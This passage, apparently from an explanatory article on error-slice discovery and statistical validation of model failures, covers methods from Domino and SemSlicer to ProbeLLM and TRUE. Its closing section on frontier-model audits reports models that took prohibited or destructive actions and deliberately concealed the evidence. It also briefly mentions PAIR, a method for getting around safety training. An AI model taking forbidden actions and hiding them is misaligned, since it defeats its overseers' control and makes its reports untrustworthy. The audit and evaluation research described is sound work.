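|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
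| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's slices helped people more than random failures did (p < 0.001). PlaneSpot's advantage over random failures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), although participants found its slices about as easy to describe as Domino's. People who looked at 20 random failures and guessed were right about a third of the time, so without this baseline the methods would have seemed more useful than they were.

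Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. Of the PlaneSpot and Domino descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from those two methods. The rank correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was 0.06 (p = 0.60). With about 85 descriptions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.27, so the study rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The link may be weak because failures taken from a group that the model mostly handles well can be easy to describe, as in the zebra example.

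Participants also disagreed about what the images in each slice had in common. All three people wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 PlaneSpot and Domino slices, including one described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30%, no two descriptions were equivalent. These figures may understate the disagreement, because the researchers treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

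Some of the disagreement may come from slices that mix several failures. In a pilot study, people often described a slice as two groups joined by "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The main study asked for a single group, so two people could each describe a different part of the same slice. Such disagreement isn't necessarily a problem for a developer, who can test each description as a separate hypothesis.

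### How the choice of test images changes the result

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found their images. They repeated the analysis in two other ways:

| Source of the slice | Main analysis | Compared with all images of the object | Contrastive retrieval, compared with all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
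| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% |

CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views highest, and these are easy for the model. The model recognised 88% of the 100 broccoli photographs that CLIP ranked highest but only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. If it recognises 60% of the images that match some description of broccoli, that is 28 points lower than for the top 100, so the description counts as correct. But it is 2 points higher than for all the broccoli photographs, so the description counts as wrong if those are used for the comparison. Johnson and colleagues chose the top 100 for their main analysis because CLIP had also picked the matching images, so both samples should share its bias towards easy views.

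Contrastive retrieval ranks images by how much better they fit the description than they fit the plain phrase "a photo of [object]". In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the images it retrieved were real matches, compared with 48% for ordinary retrieval. Its matches were also harder for the model, which recognised 30% of them, compared with 47% of those from ordinary retrieval.

Domino came first and random misses last in all three analyses, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any claim that about half the descriptions were right. That figure is also uncertain because the matching photographs came from the pool that the methods had searched, and could include members of the slice itself. For a rare group, failures from the slice could make up a large part of a sample of 15 to 40 images and exaggerate the gap. The 44 untested descriptions probably concern rare groups too, and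 nobody knows how many were correct. The participants were students looking at everyday objects, and radiologists looking at X-rays might form better hypotheses, or at least different ones.

### Collecting the whole group with SemSlicer

The images most similar to a description may be an unrepresentative sample. The alternative is to check every example in a dataset, which used to require a lot of human labour. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, which uses language models to do this checking for text.

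SemSlicer's running example is a developer who suspects that a toxic-comment classifier does badly on comments related to Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss a comment that only mentions Saudi Arabia. SemSlicer turns the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" In the most accurate fully automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo answers the question for eight varied examples. Flan-T5, a smaller and cheaper model, then labels the whole dataset using those answers as a guide. The developer can measure the classifier's accuracy on everything labelled "yes", including the comments it got right.

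Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members, from four datasets. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of retrieved texts that belong to the group) and recall (the share of the group that is retrieved). SemSlicer averaged 72% when it ran automatically and 76% when a person helped write the question. Labelling 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

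These scores allow for many mistakes, though some may be in the answer key. The researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently wrongly included and judged that 24 of them did belong to the group.

Wrongly included texts usually make a failure look smaller. If 60% of the retrieved comments belong to the group and the classifier performs at its average level on the rest, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6. Larger gaps can still be detected. The classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's imperfect versions of those groups were accurate enough to detect all seven failures.

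SemSlicer also raised one false alarm, for comments about gay people in a hate speech dataset. The classifier was 71% accurate on the comments that were actually about gay people, compared with 69% on average, but only 64% accurate on the comments SemSlicer selected. The comments it wrongly included must have been unusually hard to classify. Some may well have been about trans people, a group for which the classifier was only 53% accurate. Developers should read a sample of the comments the labelling model included before trusting an apparent drop in accuracy.

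### Forty slices with forty images each

Even a perfectly chosen sample has some sampling error. Suppose a model recognises 80% of all giraffes, and a developer finds that it recognises 28 out of 40 giraffes that fit some description, which is 70%. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 0.072

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 56% to 84%. The true gap could therefore be more than 20 points or nothing at all. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows:

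| Matching images | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|
| 15 | ± 23 points |
| 40 | ± 14 points |
| 160 | ± 7 points |
| 320 | ± 5 points |

The reference accuracy has an error of its own. For 80% measured on 100 images, it is about 8 points either way.

Testing many slices adds another difficulty. Suppose the developer tests 40 descriptions, none of which is true, and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05. She should expect

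40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms

and, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Two false alarms may be tolerable if there are many real failures among the 40, but not if there are few. If each test detects a real failure 80% of the time, the results would look like this on average:

| Real failures among the 40 | Real ones detected | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
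|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 54% |

The last column is roughly the false discovery rate, which SpotCheck could measure directly because its answer key was complete.

Requiring a large gap also reduces false alarms, provided there are enough images. Suppose the model is 80% accurate both on a group and on the class as a whole. With 40 matching images and 100 reference images, the measured gap will exceed 20 points about 0.5% of the time, or 0.2 false alarms in 40 tests. With only 15 matching images, this will happen about 4% of the time, or 1.7 false alarms in 40 tests. Johnson and colleagues' minimum of 15 images was therefore fairly lenient.

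Two standard methods correct for running multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 tests a finding counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than r × q/40, and accepts the findings ranked 1 to r. If q is 10%, a lone finding needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, but ten findings can pass together if the largest of their p-values is at most 0.025.

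### Slice Finder and the need for two tests

Researchers took this problem seriously early on. Slice Finder, the tool for tabular data mentioned at the start, dates from 2018, before any of the embedding methods described above. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, treat every slice as a hypothesis that has to pass two tests. Welch's t-test checks whether the model's average loss is significantly higher on the slice than on the rest of the data. The effect size checks whether the difference is large enough to matter:

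effect size = √2 × (mean loss on slice − mean loss elsewhere) / √(variance on slice + variance elsewhere)

A value of 1 means that the averages are about one standard deviation apart.

A slice needs to pass tests of both statistical significance and effect size, because a trivial difference can be significant in a very large slice, and a few unlucky predictions can produce a large effect size in a tiny one. Chung and colleagues ran some of their experiments on census data without the significance test. The results included a slice of 14,065 married people and a slice of seven people with a particular mix of capital gains and education, both with an effect size of 0.58.

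Slice Finder corrects for multiple testing with alpha-investing. The search starts with a small allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and increases it after each discovery. Unlike the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections, this method doesn't require knowing in advance how many slices will be tested, so it suits a developer exploring data interactively. Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first because they are more likely to be real.

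However, the budget should also account for the slices that the search looked at and discarded, and it doesn't. Slice Finder runs the significance test only on slices that have already passed the effect-size threshold on the same data, and many small slices can pass that threshold by luck.

### Why the search data cannot also be the test data

A developer who collects every image that fits a description avoids the zebra problem, but she can still be misled if she takes those images from the data she searched. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each of 40 groups, and the test set has 40 images of each. The groups will average eight errors each, but the worst-looking group will have about 14, an accuracy of about 66%. A search for failures will find that group. If she measures it again on the same images, she will get 66% again, but on new images she should expect 80%.

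In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about documents from the LongBench v2 benchmark and compared its error rates on questions with and without various properties. They used half the data to find patterns and the other half to check them. On the first half, the error rate was 36 percentage points lower for texts with many entity phrases (roughly, names). On the second half, it was only 5 points lower. This pattern was a relative strength, but apparent weaknesses shrink in the same way.

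A correction for multiple tests would also have caught it. The pattern had a p-value of 0.008 on the first half, but it was the best of 34 candidates, and the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment raises the p-value to 0.28.

Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine, an algorithm that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates. It found a group of LongBench questions, defined by three properties, on which Claude was wrong 93% of the time, compared with 51% overall. When the researchers tested 41 individual properties with their own procedure, JANUS, none passed even the first stage. A developer who saw only the SliceLine result could easily have taken it for a serious failure mode.

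JANUS shuffles each property's labels among the questions to estimate how large a difference chance can produce, then checks any pattern that passes this test on the held-out half. The held-out check appears to be the more valuable part. In simulations based on the LongBench data but with no real patterns, JANUS reported at least one false pattern 23% of the time before that check and 8.5% of the time after it. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, the rates were lower, at 4.6% before and 1.4% after, so there seems to be little reason to use the shuffled labels instead.

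Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each half, which makes real differences harder to confirm. With 75 to 80 examples in each half, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. A description that fails such a test may still be true, so the developer has to look at the interval around the measured difference to see what the data can rule out.

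The test set also stops being new once someone has used it to revise a description. In a case study by Yang and colleagues, a researcher asked SemSlicer for texts about gender, read them, and realised that the texts of interest were about power imbalances. Revisions like this are sensible and probably common, but if the researcher has already seen how the model did on those texts, the revised description needs to be tested on new data.

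New data is easier to get for generative models, because a developer can send more prompts. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that investigate another model and report patterns in its behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. There was no answer key, so the paper estimated the false discovery rate (the share of reported patterns that are false) by trying to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries. When the investigating models relied on their own judgement, between 40% and 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method.

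Madras and colleagues then gave each method half of its queries for finding patterns and kept the other half for testing them. This split and a correction for multiple tests lowered the false discovery rate to around their 10% target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

Their correction uses e-values, which stay valid when the hypotheses overlap in complicated ways, as descriptions of failures often do. An e-value is like the winnings from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis that there is no pattern. If there is none, the bet returns at most a dollar on average, so a large return is evidence of a pattern. One way to get an e-value from a p-value is

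e = κ × p^(κ − 1), for some κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50. To keep the false discovery rate below 10% among 40 hypotheses, the basic procedure accepts the k largest e-values if k times the smallest of them is at least 40/0.1 = 400. Eight patterns with e-values of 50 would pass together, but one alone would not. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would easily accept a single p-value of 0.0001, so the extra safety of e-values means fewer discoveries. Madras and colleagues recover some of the lost discoveries with DISCO, a method that sets its threshold by the number of hypotheses it actually tested instead of the most it could have tested.

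### GH-ESD: errors should rise with the fit

The tests so far require deciding whether each example fits a description, but many descriptions have no sharp boundary. A person can hide a bicycle slightly or almost completely. *GH-ESD* uses these differences in degree by requiring errors to become more frequent as the fit score (described earlier) rises. If a detector misses 15% of the bicycles that are slightly hidden and 45% of those that are mostly hidden, the description has probably captured something that affects the detector. If it misses 30% of both, how much of the bicycle is hidden probably isn't the cause, even if 30% is a high error rate.

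The method largely avoids the zebra problem. Its descriptions come from a language model's general knowledge of the task and from captions of sampled images, rather than from a cluster of failures. It also scores the objects the detector got right. It ignores objects with a score of 0.5 or less, most of which have little to do with the description.

The test has three possible outcomes. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed because errors rose clearly with the score. "Very distant cars" failed because the trend was inconsistent. This is a little surprising, since distant objects are usually hard to detect. The vision-language model may just be bad at judging distance. "Cars occluded severely by trees" was inconclusive because there were too few examples, so more data could settle it.

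On the GESD benchmark, this test gave an F1 score 3.7% higher on average than accepting descriptions whose error rate exceeded a threshold. The stricter version, based on rank correlation, scored 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the default. The results remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

### Looking for counterexamples

Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking a description of a failure retrieve the examples most similar to those that suggested it. If those examples were failures, their nearest neighbours will often be failures too, so the developer will become more confident whether or not the description is right. Johnson and colleagues suggest retrieving examples that contradict the description.

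One kind of counterexample is an example that fits the description but that the model gets right. The slice left out counterexamples of this kind, the 180 zebras with people that the model recognised. If such examples are common, the description is false or too broad. For instance, the model may fail only when a person is standing in front of the zebra.

Failures that don't fit the description can also show that it is too narrow. For example, if a model relies on the background to classify birds, a developer who fixed only its failures on waterbirds on land would miss its failures on landbirds on water.

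The most useful comparisons change one thing at a time. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues gave the example of a model that recognises 41.2% of tennis rackets in photographs without people. That figure alone could mean that the model is bad at recognising tennis rackets in general. But it recognises 86.6% of them when people are present, so the absence of people is a much better explanation.

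A single counterexample rarely disproves a described failure, because the description is usually a claim about rates. If a model is 80% accurate on a class but 60% accurate on some group within it, the 20-point gap is serious, yet the model still classifies most images in the group correctly. A developer who rejected the description after seeing a few of these successes would be judging a rate from too few images.

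## Searching beyond the labelled test set

Testing a description requires new data, but the methods that produce the descriptions mostly search a labelled dataset that somebody has already collected. They will miss any failure that the dataset doesn't contain. Searching further afield brings in a second kind of missing ground truth:

| What is missing | Example | What can take its place |
|---|---|---|
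| A list of groups | Labelled photographs of birds, with no record of the background | A slice discovery method, followed by a test of each description |
| Correct answers for the inputs | Unlabelled photographs from a camera in use | A person who labels selected inputs, a calculation, a reliable source, or the user's own instruction |

Suppose a dataset of cats and dogs contains no white dogs. One classifier recognises every white dog, another calls them all cats, and the two agree on everything else. Their results on this dataset are identical, so any method that uses only those results must return the same slices for both. The classifiers would disagree on unlabelled photographs of white dogs, but the method still couldn't identify which one was wrong without labels.

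A larger dataset makes such gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the inputs a model receives in use, a random test set of 1,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

### Unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines an unknown unknown as an error that a model makes with high confidence. In the paper's example, all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown. A classifier can separate these images by colour alone, so it will confidently label a white dog as a cat. Errors made with low confidence are known unknowns, and a developer can find many of them by checking the model's lowest-confidence predictions.

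Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the developer has plenty of unlabelled data and an oracle, usually a person, who can supply the true label for a limited number of inputs. The problem is choosing which inputs to ask about. Their method considers only inputs that the classifier assigns to one chosen class with confidence above 65%, such as photographs it labels as cats.

The first stage divides these predictions into partitions without using any labels. Each partition has a short rule, such as the presence of certain words in a review or certain patches in an image. The algorithm chooses rules that group inputs with similar features and confidence, on the theory that the model probably treats such inputs alike.

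The second stage treats the partitions as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm first asks the oracle about one random member of each partition. It then repeatedly picks the partition with the highest value of

average reward + uncertainty bonus

and asks about another random member. A confident error earns a reward of 1, minus a charge for the labelling. The bonus is larger for partitions with few labels so far, so one unlucky draw doesn't rule a partition out.

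Each query also uses up an example, so a partition that had many errors can run out of them. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to old results. If 40 unlabelled examples remained in a partition after an earlier query and 30 remain now, the earlier result counts 30/40 = 0.75 times as much as a new one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried this on photographs of cats and dogs, with a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black. One partition contained white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The algorithm made few queries about the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training, and many about the two groups of dogs. When it could get labels for a fifth of the confident predictions, it came closer to an ideal strategy than checking predictions at random, the least confident predictions, or the images least like the training data.

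The method works only if the features can separate the failing group from everything else. If they can't, the errors found so far don't help locate others, and no algorithm will do better than blind search. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the failures by removing groups from the training data. Natural failures may be less concentrated, which would make the partitions less useful.

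### Errors beyond what the confidence predicts

A confident error isn't necessarily a sign that anything is wrong with the model. If a model is 65% confident in each of 100 predictions, it should get about 35 of them wrong. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that a search for confident errors may therefore find only the errors that the model's confidence already predicted. They propose counting errors against that prediction:

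standardised discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the checked predictions

The denominator is the number of errors to expect if the confidence is accurate. Here are two invented searches:

| | Predictions checked | Average confidence | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 100 | 70% | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Search B | 100 | 95% | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |

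Search A found twice as many errors as Search B, but a developer could have expected all of them from the model's confidence. Search B found a region where the model is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies.

Maurer and Bennette designed a search to find such regions. An error made with confidence c earns a reward of log(1/(1 − c)), which is 1.0 at 65% confidence and 3.0 at 95%. The search also favours errors that are spread across the data. On photographs of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of the bandit method. On two text datasets, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 65% threshold, and all the methods did about equally well, including one that only checked the least confident predictions above it.

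The objection is sound, but the ratio measures overconfidence, not a performance gap. Suppose a classifier is 60% confident on waterbirds on land and gets 60% of them right. The ratio is 1, yet the group is a serious error slice if the classifier is 97% accurate elsewhere. The ratio is also noisy when few errors are expected. If the confidence predicts one error, three or more will occur by chance about 8% of the time, giving a ratio of at least 3.

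### Predicting slices outside the validation set

An oracle can label only the inputs that somebody has already collected. More recent methods also propose which inputs to collect or generate. *HiBug2* does this by describing every image with tags such as "object colour: white" and "object pose: sitting", then looking for combinations on which the model does badly. Many possible combinations never occur in the validation set, so it predicts further error slices in two ways:

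- Tag substitution starts from a known error slice and replaces one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute, as judged by CLIP. If a model fails on white, sitting teddy bears, for example, the next guess might be cream-coloured ones.
- The instruction-based method asks GPT for combinations likely to cause errors in the task, without telling it anything about the model.

These are only guesses until someone tests the model on matching images. On average, the models did worse on the predicted slices than they did overall:

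| Task | Drop with tag substitution | Drop with the instruction-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Estimating people's poses | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Detecting objects | 64.6% | 18.0% |

The drops for pose estimation and tag substitution in object detection are large. For bears, however, the average predicted slice would not meet *HiBug2*'s own definition of an error slice, which requires performance at least 0.2 below the overall figure. The averages also don't show how many individual predictions were right. It would be useful to compare the predicted slices with random combinations of tags that the validation set lacks, since unusual combinations may be harder for a model whether or not anyone predicted them.

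### FailureAtlas and image generators

An image generator's prompt states what the image should show, so the image can be checked against it. If the prompt is "a wooden table", the image should show a table made of wood. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this to search for failures without a test set. Its method, FailureAtlas, builds prompts from 758 things, such as animals and tools, and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and weather.

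The search tests each thing alone ("dog"), then with one attribute ("jumping dog"), then with two. The image generator draws 25 images for each prompt, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the combination counts as an error slice, and the search skips all longer prompts that contain it. This pruning assumes that extra attributes make a prompt harder, though "a red strawberry", for example, can be easier than "a strawberry". But pruning leaves the shortest failing prompt, which is usually the most informative.

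A small neural network also learns from the results so far and moves the prompts most likely to fail to the front of the queue. The search tested about 12,500 prompts to find 10,000 error slices in the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. At the layer's overall failure rate, finding that many would have taken about 23,000 prompts.

| Layer | Stable Diffusion 1.5: error slices / prompts tested | SDXL Turbo: error slices / prompts tested |
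|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 162 / 758 (21%) | 91 / 758 (12%) |
| One attribute | 113,418 / 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 / 150,170 (72%) |
| Two attributes | 133,850 / 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 / 889,487 (37%) |
| Total | 247,430 / 439,467 (56%) | 439,942 / 1,040,415 (42%) |

The newer generator, SDXL Turbo, had far more error slices in total, although it failed on a smaller share of prompts in every layer. It passed more of the short prompts, so the search pruned less and tested more of the long ones. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing totals between models.

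The totals also don't measure how many separate weaknesses a generator has. One that can't draw a sitting animal might add dozens of slices to the list, one per species. *HiBug2* reports a similar overlap among its own slices, since repairing one also improved accuracy on others that shared a tag with it. A fixed threshold of 80% also doesn't measure a performance gap, because when 84% of the prompts in a layer fail, most of the failing prompts are no worse than usual for that layer.

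Some of the error slices are probably measurement errors. A generator that draws an object correctly 85% of the time has a 16% chance of scoring below 80% on 25 images. The vision-language model also makes mistakes, agreeing with people 96% of the time about which object an image showed but only about 85% of the time about attributes. But Chen and colleagues' examples are convincing. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 often failed to draw a sitting zebra.

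The vocabulary and the test prompts limit what the search can find. The vocabulary covers about 90% of the things and attributes in four collections of captions and prompts, but it leaves out proper names. Each test prompt describes only one kind of thing, so a generator that confuses the colours of two objects in the same picture could pass every test.

### ProbeLLM's broad and local search

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) searches for questions that a language model gets wrong. It starts with failures from five established benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, Python programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. Another language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then writes new questions in two ways. Broad search groups the questions collected so far by topic, and the model writes one on a different topic. In local search, it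 changes details of an existing question, such as the names in it, to see whether the failure recurs.

ProbeLLM organises the questions as a tree, in which each question branches off from the one that prompted it. At each step it chooses between broad and local search, then works down the chosen tree to decide which question to build on. Both choices use the same rule, which picks the branch with the highest score:

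score = failures / probes in the branch + β × √(log(total probes) / probes in the branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second favours those with few probes so far. Suppose ProbeLLM has run 20 probes, and β is 0.5:

| | Probes | Failures | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Broad search | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

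ProbeLLM runs another local probe. If the model answers it correctly, the local score falls to 0.78 while the broad score stays at 0.79, so the next probe is broad. A larger β makes the search switch sooner. With β = 1, ProbeLLM would have run a broad probe instead of this local one, because broad search would have scored 1.17 and local search 1.05.

In the main experiments, each model answered 100 probes per benchmark, or 500 in total. The search focuses on weak spots, so the error rates are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 50% to 68% of the questions wrong, depending on the starting benchmark.

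These figures don't estimate how often a model fails in use, because the search picks questions like those the model has already failed. They also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% wrong when Llama 3.3 70B did. To estimate a failure rate in use, a developer would have to draw a random sample of real requests that fit a description from ProbeLLM and measure the model's accuracy on them.

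### When the reference answer is wrong

Testing a model on a new factual question requires a reference answer, whereas a generated image can be checked against its prompt. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct response will be marked as a failure. ProbeLLM therefore uses only questions with definite answers, and the model that writes them can run Python code or search the web to work out and check each answer. GPT-5.2 then judges whether the tested model's response matches the reference answer.

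Five computer science students audited samples of the results:

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| The question is answerable | 93.6% |
| The question is unambiguous | 96.4% |
| The reference answer is correct | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2 judged the response correctly | 100% |
| They could spot which of five failures came from another cluster | 93.3% (20% by chance) |
| The description is faithful, specific and useful | 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 out of 5 |

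These are good results, but a 6.4% error rate in the reference answers matters more than it seems to, because the errors end up disproportionately among the failures. Suppose that 64 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and the tested model answers all 64 correctly. The resulting 64 false failures would make up 8% of the apparent failures for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed about 80% of ProbeLLM's questions, and 22% for GPT-5.2 itself, which failed about 29%.

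The problem therefore gets worse as models improve. It may also explain why all four models that Huang and colleagues tested had higher error rates on questions written by Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker of the two alternative question writers, than on those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wrong answers on a common theme can also form a coherent cluster, as seems to have happened with the programming tasks in FailureScope. The audit is a weaker safeguard for the hardest questions. For example, one of GPT-5.2's failure clusters concerned hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy, and computer science students would have to rely heavily on the supporting evidence to check such an answer.

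### Describing a failure by where it stops

ProbeLLM groups failures by topic and type of error. GPT-5.2 writes a short account of how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, and an embedding model turns the question and this account into a single list of numbers. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense regions among these lists and labels everything outside them as noise. Without the account, the clusters would mostly reflect what the questions are about.

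To describe a cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few failures from the centre, which show the typical mistake. It adds failures from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs should keep the description from being too broad. Suppose the central failures are all word problems about trains. Given only these, the language model might write "fails on problems about trains". If the nearest successes are train problems in which both trains leave at the same time, a better description is "fails when the trains leave at different times".

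Including successes improves on most of the methods described earlier, which show a person failures or a mixture chosen for its high error rate. But the successes are used only to write the description. Huang and colleagues had people rate how well each description fitted the evidence in its cluster, which is an easier test than predicting results on new questions. Johnson and colleagues found with images that a description can fit a slice well and still be wrong about the wider group.

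### Are ProbeLLM's failure modes new?

Huang and colleagues compared the clusters from ProbeLLM with clusters of the same models' failures on existing benchmarks:

| Model | Clusters from benchmarks (average size) | Clusters from ProbeLLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

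For Llama, both sets of clusters contain about 240 failures, but ProbeLLM's set has nearly five times as many clusters, so the extra clusters don't come from having more failures. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a finer and more varied picture of the model's weaknesses.

The search itself may account for part of the difference. Local search generates variations on individual questions, which will usually be close together in the embedding. A single failed question can therefore grow into a dense cluster, whereas benchmark questions are mostly independent. Keeping only one question from each family of variants and counting the clusters again would help check this.

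The evidence for novelty comes from a second comparison, in which Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and clustered them together. Few clusters contained failures from both, and many contained only failures from ProbeLLM. This is reasonable evidence that ProbeLLM's failures differ from those on the benchmarks, but they might differ mainly in style. Questions by GPT-5.2 are probably more similar to each other than to questions that people wrote years ago, and embeddings can reflect that similarity. It would help to know how many clusters two separate runs of ProbeLLM share, because if they also shared few, the small overlap with the benchmarks would be very weak evidence of novelty.

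Even a perfect comparison could show only that a failure is new relative to these five benchmarks. The model's developers might already know about it, or it might be well known from another benchmark.

Many of the failures also belong to no cluster. The noise rate, the share of failures that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered, ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 37% for ProbeLLM, 61% for AutoDetect (an earlier method for finding weaknesses) and 77% for PAIR. PAIR was a poor comparison, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because it is designed to get around a model's safety training. A low noise rate also doesn't guarantee a low false discovery rate, since variants of a question with a wrong reference answer would still cluster together.

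Huang and colleagues also repeated the clustering with 25 different settings. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they counted how often the pair stayed together. The average was between 55% and 82%, depending on the model. They call this consistently high, but at 55%, a pair is separated under nearly half of the settings on average. They also trained models on the failures.

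### TRUE: adding and removing the suspected cause

Clusters and descriptions can only suggest a cause. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests a suspected cause by editing the questions. A language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones and proposes failure modes for a group of similar problems. The method then adds a failure mode to problems the tested model solved and removes it from those the model failed, recomputing the correct answer where necessary. If the failure mode is real, accuracy should fall when it is added and rise when it is removed.

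Several failure modes can occur in the same problem, so Yang uses Shapley values to divide up the blame. The Shapley value of a failure mode is the change in accuracy that it causes, averaged over the possible orders in which the modes could be added. Suppose there are two:

| Failure modes present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90% |
| A only | 60% |
| B only | 80% |
| Both | 40% |

Adding A causes a loss of 30 points if B is absent and 40 if B is present, so A's share of the loss is the average, 35 points. B alone causes a loss of 10 points, and adding it to A causes a loss of 20, so its share is 15. The shares add up to the total loss of 50 points. The number of combinations doubles with each extra failure mode, and Yang limited the analysis to five, which gives 32 combinations.

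The largest value was 0.37, for calculating areas in a group of school mathematics problems. In programs with loops or recursion, the largest was 0.27, for tracking values that change as the program runs.

Editing a question and asking it again tests cause more directly than a cluster can. It resembles pasting the same bird onto a new background, as the design of Waterbirds allows. But it needs two controls. The first is to ask the original questions again, unchanged. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. When the questions are repeated, accuracy will fall from 100% to 80% on those it first got right and rise from 0% to 80% on those it got wrong. A researcher who had edited the questions in between could easily attribute either change to the edit.

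The other control is an edit of similar size that is unrelated to the suspected cause. For example, one of Yang's failure modes for logic puzzles is "overlooking constraints". Adding constraints also makes a puzzle longer and more complicated, so accuracy could drop mainly for those reasons.

Yang also repeated the analysis on random subsets of the problems. Two lists of five failure modes typically had four or five in common, but their order of importance was less stable. With 40 problems, the rank correlation between runs averaged 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A developer could use such a list to decide what to investigate but probably shouldn't rely on the order to decide what to fix first.

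### Open-ended audits of frontier models

Companies that build frontier models also search for harmful behaviour, which often has no reference answer. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic described a broad search in which its researchers thought of settings where an AI agent's failure could plausibly do harm and wrote them up as simulated deployments. Before a manual stage, they ran models through these deployments using Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing a model's behaviour over many simulated turns. Like ProbeLLM's broad search, this can reach situations that no dataset contains, but someone still has to think of the settings.

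Reading a model's output isn't always enough to confirm what a search finds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, describes cases in which models took prohibited actions and then concealed the evidence. A transcript alone may not distinguish deliberate concealment from careless reporting. According to Failure First's analysis of the card, white-box evidence, which comes from inside the model, confirmed that the concealment was intentional. That evidence doesn't establish how often the behaviour occurs.

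Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. The same analysis reports a destructive-action rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview in one evaluation, down from 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. At a rate of 0.8%, 100 independent tests would include no destructive actions about 45% of the time.

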